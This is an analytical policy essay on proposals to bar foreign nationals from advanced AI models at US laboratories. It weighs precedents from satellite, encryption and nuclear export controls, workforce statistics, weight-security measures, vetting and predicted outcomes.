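Visas became a second worry. In the documents it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI policy could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Companies list a wide range of risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that officials were planning anything.

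The administration was also making skilled immigration harder. It had proposed a $103,265 fee on some H-1B petitions after a judge blocked an earlier $100,000 fee, and it wanted to end the 60-day grace period that lets foreign workers stay in the country after losing their jobs. Rahman reports that it had suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from a labor certification program that many foreign workers need to go through to get a green card. Export law makes green card delays more important, because foreign engineers remain exposed to orders like the one in June until they get their green cards.

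## What the three cases predict for AI laboratories

If the government barred foreign staff from advanced AI models for good, the satellite, cryptography and nuclear cases would be the best guide to what would follow. Opponents of such a ban can use them to argue that:

1. AI laboratories depend heavily on foreign nationals;
2. the people a ban shuts out can do the same work elsewhere;
3. a laboratory cannot lock up its secrets without also locking up its work;
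4. safety research needs the very things the ban controls;
5. governments take years to undo such rules.

If these claims all hold, a ban leaves the country less safe and with less talent, protects little, and stays in force after the reasons for it are gone. The evidence for them is uneven, and AI differs from the older fields in ways that support arguments both for and against a ban.

### How many staff a ban would cover

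A ban under export law would apply to foreign persons, a category that excludes citizens, green-card holders and protected refugees. Most published figures count a different group. "Foreign-born" includes naturalized citizens, and "foreign-educated" can include an American who went to college in Toronto.

Six of the eight people who introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, were born outside the United States, according to Lawfare. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Meta's first 11 hires for its superintelligence laboratory were all immigrants who had studied abroad, seven of them born in China. But birthplace is a poor guide to legal status. In its story on the June 2026 order, the British broadcaster LBC named three well-known Anthropic staff born abroad. The order did not apply to one of them, Andrej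 Karpathy, because he had a green card.

Just Security cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. This widely used estimate combines birthplace with education and does not measure how many researchers would lose access under deemed-export rules.

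*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), uses education alone. It samples more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most selective. Fifty-seven percent had earned their first degree in China and 13 percent in the United States. The conference is an imperfect guide to the leading companies, which keep much of their best work private.

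Two other figures come closer to counting foreign persons. International students made up 80 percent of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at American universities in 2023, according to the National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026). They were neither citizens nor permanent residents, so nearly all would count as foreign persons if a laboratory hired them on graduation. The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that H-1B holders are only 4.3 percent of the country's AI workforce. This estimate leaves out people on other visas and includes tens of thousands of jobs outside the leading laboratories.

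The share at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI is probably well above 4 percent and below 80 percent, because many former students have since obtained green cards. Neither company has published its share, but both are hiring more people on visas. From the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, certified H-1B applications, an early step in hiring, rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI (Business Today, 2026).

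The claim of dependence is therefore sound, but a ban would fall mainly on recent recruits and on people from countries with long waits for green cards. It would also come when the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has already fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that more still arrive than leave.

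### Where excluded researchers could go

Encryption work could move abroad easily because a cryptographer needed little more than a computer. By 1999, companies in 35 foreign countries sold encryption products. A satellite engineer needed an employer with a factory, which Europe could offer. A weapons physicist needed a government willing to build reactors and plutonium plants. Even with veterans of Los Alamos, Britain took more than five years from deciding to build a bomb to first testing one.

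AI researchers fall somewhere between the cryptographers and the satellite engineers. They can take their ideas with them when they move, but testing the most ambitious ones requires computing clusters that few organizations can afford.

China is the obvious alternative. Ma and Yang found that 41 percent of the researchers in their sample worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022 the United States had led, with 46 percent to China's 27. According to a Hoover Institution report described in Fortune, nearly all the researchers behind five foundational papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had also studied in the United States, and most of those went home.

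The DeepSeek figures support arguments both for and against excluding foreign researchers. They show that excluded researchers would have somewhere to go, but also that American universities were already training people for a rival when no ban was in place.

The number of laboratories a ban covered would matter as much as its strictness. The June order named one company's models, so an unhappy engineer could have looked for a job at another American laboratory. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, had already left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives called China a serious security threat, The Star reported. A rule covering every American laboratory would leave only employers abroad. Some AI workers are already taking jobs there. Among those in the United States who changed jobs, the share who moved to one in another country rose from just under 3 percent in 2021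 to nearly 6 percent in 2025, according to the European research group interface.

China's travel limits on its own AI researchers may make returning less attractive to those abroad. On September 28, 2026, Bloomberg reported that officials had begun requiring the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives to get approval before even short trips abroad, according to the Taiwanese news article *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). Some leading AI staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek had needed approval for their own trips since earlier in the year. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that Beijing planned to extend the requirement to more people over time, though the measures did not ban all travel.

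China's published law is narrower than these reports suggest. Under exit rules in force since September 15, officials may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving after a violation of export-control or technology-trade rules that may threaten industrial or technological security. The lawyers Song and Guan point out that a person's occupation or employer alone is not enough. As of November 6, Timewell (2026), a Japanese company, had found no detailed rules for applying this power and no reported case of its use.

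A Chinese researcher denied access to a model in California thus has to consider that it may be hard to leave China again after going home. Some would probably choose Canada, Britain or Singapore instead. The United States would lose less if they went there than if they went to Beijing, and a ban would be less likely to mainly strengthen China.

### Weights, methods and access

A laboratory's secrets include its model weights, its training methods and what its models can do for a user. A ban could cover any of these, but a company can separate some from everyday work more easily than others.

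Model weights are the easiest to restrict, because they are files that most staff never need to copy. A company can let an engineer run experiments on a model through a system that never releases the files. The closest precedent is the weapons laboratories of the 1990s, where thousands of foreign visitors worked in open areas while cleared staff kept the warhead designs separate. Weights are harder to guard than a warhead design in one respect, because they have to be on running servers whenever anyone uses the model, and researchers who study how a model works internally have to read them.

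Training methods are much harder to restrict. They include knowing which data to use, how to order the stages of training and which promising ideas have already failed. Staff share this knowledge in meetings and take it to their next job. The American engineers who reviewed the Long March crash had the same kind of knowledge, which was valuable because it showed others how to find a fault. To keep methods from foreign colleagues, a laboratory would have to exclude them from the meetings or divide everyone's work, as the Army did at Oak Ridge.

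Access to a finished model is more like running an encryption program, because the user learns little about how it was built and any harm comes from how they use it. Officials in Beijing drew this distinction in October, when they proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. According to a state-linked account quoted in *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), using a Chinese model abroad through a website or app would remain unrestricted, but transferring the technology or running it on foreign servers would not. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June order instead controlled access itself.

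The exception is an answer that may itself be controlled technology, such as detailed help with a weapon. A company can handle this by restricting and recording particular uses without withdrawing access to the model. The claim that secrets cannot be separated from work is therefore strong for methods but weak for weights. For access to a model, it holds only when the work requires the dangerous answers themselves.

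### Testing models for dangerous abilities

Safety testers are the people most likely to need dangerous answers from a model. To find out whether it could help someone make a chemical weapon, they have to ask it, often with the safeguards off, and judge its answers. Just Security warns that such a test could release controlled information to whoever runs it. A laboratory cannot always know in advance whether an answer will fall under the stricter arms rules, which presume denial of license applications for Chinese nationals, so it may have to keep Chinese nationals off this work entirely.

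A company could reduce the problem by letting a few approved chemists read the answers while other staff design the tests and see only the scores. Feynman argued at Oak Ridge that people cannot follow safety rules they do not understand, which counts against this arrangement. A tester who sees only a low score may not notice that the model misunderstood the question.

Before release, a laboratory's staff work with versions of a model that are usually more capable and less restricted than the public will get. The people who build safeguards need those versions, so a ban that covered internal models would take foreign safety researchers off their work, along with the foreign engineers who make models more powerful. Anthropic finished one urgent repair during the 18-day June order, but a year-long order might disrupt such work more.

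Export rules could also restrict outside testers. Nearly all employees of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, are foreign persons under American law. A worldwide license requirement like June's would cover them unless officials made an exception. DW, citing the New York Times, noted that the June order could also keep Anthropic's own employees in Canada and Britain from using the models. NASA's space station partners had a similar problem when the agency's contractors needed agreements before talking to them.

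Exemptions for allied governments are easy to write once someone asks for them. The June 26 letter exempted trusted partners after two weeks, though only for Mythos 5. Quick, broad government action is therefore likely to harm safety work, but much of that harm is avoidable.

### How long a ban might last

The 1999 satellite law kept commercial satellites on the Munitions List for more than 15 years, and Congress kept weapon designs from Britain for almost 12 years. Lutnick's June order lasted 18 days. Legal form explains much of this difference, because Congress had taken away the president's power to take satellites off the list, while Lutnick could end his order with another letter.

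Such letters are easy to withdraw and easy to send again, and companies prepare for another one. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers that they needed to consider internal controls to check users' nationality. These controls may outlast the order, as export-grade encryption outlasted the rules that prompted it, and a company that has them can comply with the next ban at less cost.

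### What AI changes

Defenders of a ban have two replies that the older cases cannot answer.

A stolen AI model may do far more harm than a stolen satellite design. Chinese engineers who learned how to find a fault still had to build better rockets. A thief with a model's weights immediately has a working copy, without paying to train it and without the safeguards its maker added around it. If the model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, a single theft could do more harm than losing many hires.

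Senators who want to keep Chinese nationals out of the national laboratories add that vetting cannot solve the problem. According to New Kerala, Tom Cotton, Mike Lee and others argue that Chinese law obliges all citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and that Beijing intimidates people abroad. Vetting can't reliably predict whether an honest engineer will give in when officials visit a parent. But officials can put the same pressure on a green-card holder or a naturalized citizen with family in China, and the export rules treat both as Americans.

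The serious harm that theft would cause is a good reason to restrict everyone who can copy the weights, but a weaker reason to stop a foreign engineer from using a model that Americans can use over the internet. Stolen weights also lose value as newer models appear, much faster than stolen satellite technology does.

The other reply is that if AI systems do most of the work, a laboratory with fewer people loses less, so the old cases exaggerate the harm from exclusion. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The same researchers wrote in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that there is empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automating that research.

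But automation also makes access more valuable. A satellite engineer who had to leave a meeting could still use the same tools as everyone else. An AI researcher without the laboratory's best model would be working with last year's tools beside colleagues who each direct many AI agents, and before long the company might have little reason to employ them. Automation would therefore make a ban on access more like a ban on employment, while a limit on copying weights would remain mild. Automation might also make each remaining researcher harder to replace, if a few people's judgment guides a great deal of automated work.

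### A team of 100

An invented example shows how much depends on the kind of rule. All the numbers in it are made up.

A hypothetical team of 100 people trains a new model. Sixty are US persons (45 citizens and 15 green-card holders). The other 40 are on temporary visas, 18 of them from China, Russia or Iran and 22 from countries such as India, Canada and France. At first everyone can copy the weights. The assumed chance that a given person steals them in any year is 1 in 1,000 for US persons, 2 in 1,000 for the group of 22 and 5 in 1,000 for the group of 18. The expected number of thefts is 0.060 + 0.044 + 0.090 = 0.194 a year, or about one every five years.

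The last row of the table describes a laboratory that bars nobody but lets only 12 people copy the weights. Seven are US persons, three come from the group of 22, and two come from the group of 18.

| Rule | People barred from the team's work | People who can copy the weights | Expected thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | One in about 5 years |
| Ban on nationals of China, Russia and Iran | 18 | 82 | One in about 10 years |
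| Ban on all foreign persons | 40 | 60 | One in about 17 years |
| Limits on the most sensitive roles | 0 | 12 | One in about 43 years |

The role limits prevent the most theft and exclude the fewest people, even though the example assumes that nationality strongly predicts theft. This is because they also stop 53 of the US persons from copying the weights. They are less convenient, though, because 88 people must work through more restricted systems.

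The result depends on the limits working. If shared passwords or careless system design let about 31 people of the team's usual mix copy the files, the expected number of thefts would be the same as under the full ban, and with more than 31 it would be higher. A company with poor security might therefore have a stronger case for excluding foreigners than one with good security, although fixing the security would help more.

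Training methods would be a different case, because all 100 people need to know some of them and limits on copying files do not protect them. A ban would keep future foreign recruits from learning the methods. But if it also drove out the 40 current staff, they would take what they knew to other employers, as William Penney and the other British scientists did when Congress ended their access to American weapons work.

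### Vetting, citizenship and counterintelligence

AI laboratories can adapt the technology control plans that companies in older industries use. An aerospace company records who opened which file, but an internal AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file, so Just Security suggests that laboratories record what staff ask the model and what it answers.

It also proposes matching the level of vetting to the employee's role. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and of government lists of restricted people. For those who query unreleased models or run tests on weapons and cyberattacks, the lab would look more closely at foreign contacts. The few who could move raw weights or turn off safeguards would face scrutiny before and after hiring, modeled on the government's criteria for clearances, including money troubles and foreign ties.

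For the closer look, Just Security points to section 126.18 of the ITAR, which sets a test of "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business ties. The test is fairer than judging by passport because it is based on what a person does. But nearly every immigrant has continuing contact with people in their home country. If an employer counted weekly calls to a mother in Shanghai, the test would exclude much the same people as a nationality rule.

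Employment law limits private vetting. California requires an employer that hires an outside investigator to tell the candidate about the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, whose group works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with its subject. Government vetting, which the president offered to willing companies in a June memorandum, could avoid this problem, but it would also give officials more say over whom a laboratory employs.

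Another way to keep foreign researchers is to make them citizens sooner. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) report in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, called in April 2026 for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them. Even a green card ends the export restrictions, so this would do more for a laboratory's workforce than any licensing reform. It would not address concerns about loyalty or pressure on relatives. The OpenAI engineer accused in October of bugging a conference room already had a green card.

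Companies can sponsor employees for green cards, but they must first search properly for American candidates. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had favored visa holders (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI to pay $3.2 million to settle DOJ allegations*). The department said that OpenAI had left jobs tied to green card sponsorship off its careers website and required paper applications for them.

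Laboratories are also hiring people with intelligence experience. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the superintelligence laboratory's building. Anthropic has also told investors that people using false identities apply to work there, and that foreign states could pressure employees after they join.

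These measures apply to citizens as well as foreigners, but they can still produce the kind of suspicion that hurt recruitment at Los Alamos, especially if investigators concentrate on staff of one origin.

### Predictions

The older cases support the following predictions. Most depend on the government imposing a particular kind of rule, and the thresholds are rough judgments.

1. If a ban on all foreign persons' access to advanced models lasts six months, at least a tenth of the covered staff will leave their laboratories within a year. More will go to companies outside China than to China. Researchers could check this by following named people, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) did with 100 Chinese-origin researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019. If fewer than one in twenty leave, the older cases were a poor guide.
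2. If a ban covers only nationals of China and a few other countries, Chinese-born green-card holders will also leave at a higher rate than other green-card holders, although the ban does not apply to them. At Los Alamos, suspicion affected Asian Americans as well as the visitors whom Congress had restricted.
3. If a rule limits only who can copy weights and who runs weapons tests, foreign staff will leave no faster than their American colleagues. Hiring from abroad may still fall, so any comparison should allow for the steep decline that began before the rule.
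4. By the end of 2027, at least one leading laboratory will advertise research jobs for US persons only, on projects with no government contract and with no general rule requiring it. This would be over-compliance like that of the satellite companies, and careers pages would show it.
5. A ban that the Commerce Department imposes by letter will end or change substantially within a year. One that Congress writes into law without letting the president lift it will last at least five.
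6. The first version of any worldwide ban will not exempt allied governments' testers, and officials will add an exemption later. A published list of exemptions, or a gap in the British institute's testing, would show whether this is right.
7. Of the people whom prosecutors charge with stealing secrets from American AI laboratories by the end of 2028, at least half will be citizens, green-card holders or outsiders who never worked there. A ban on foreign staff would have stopped none of them.
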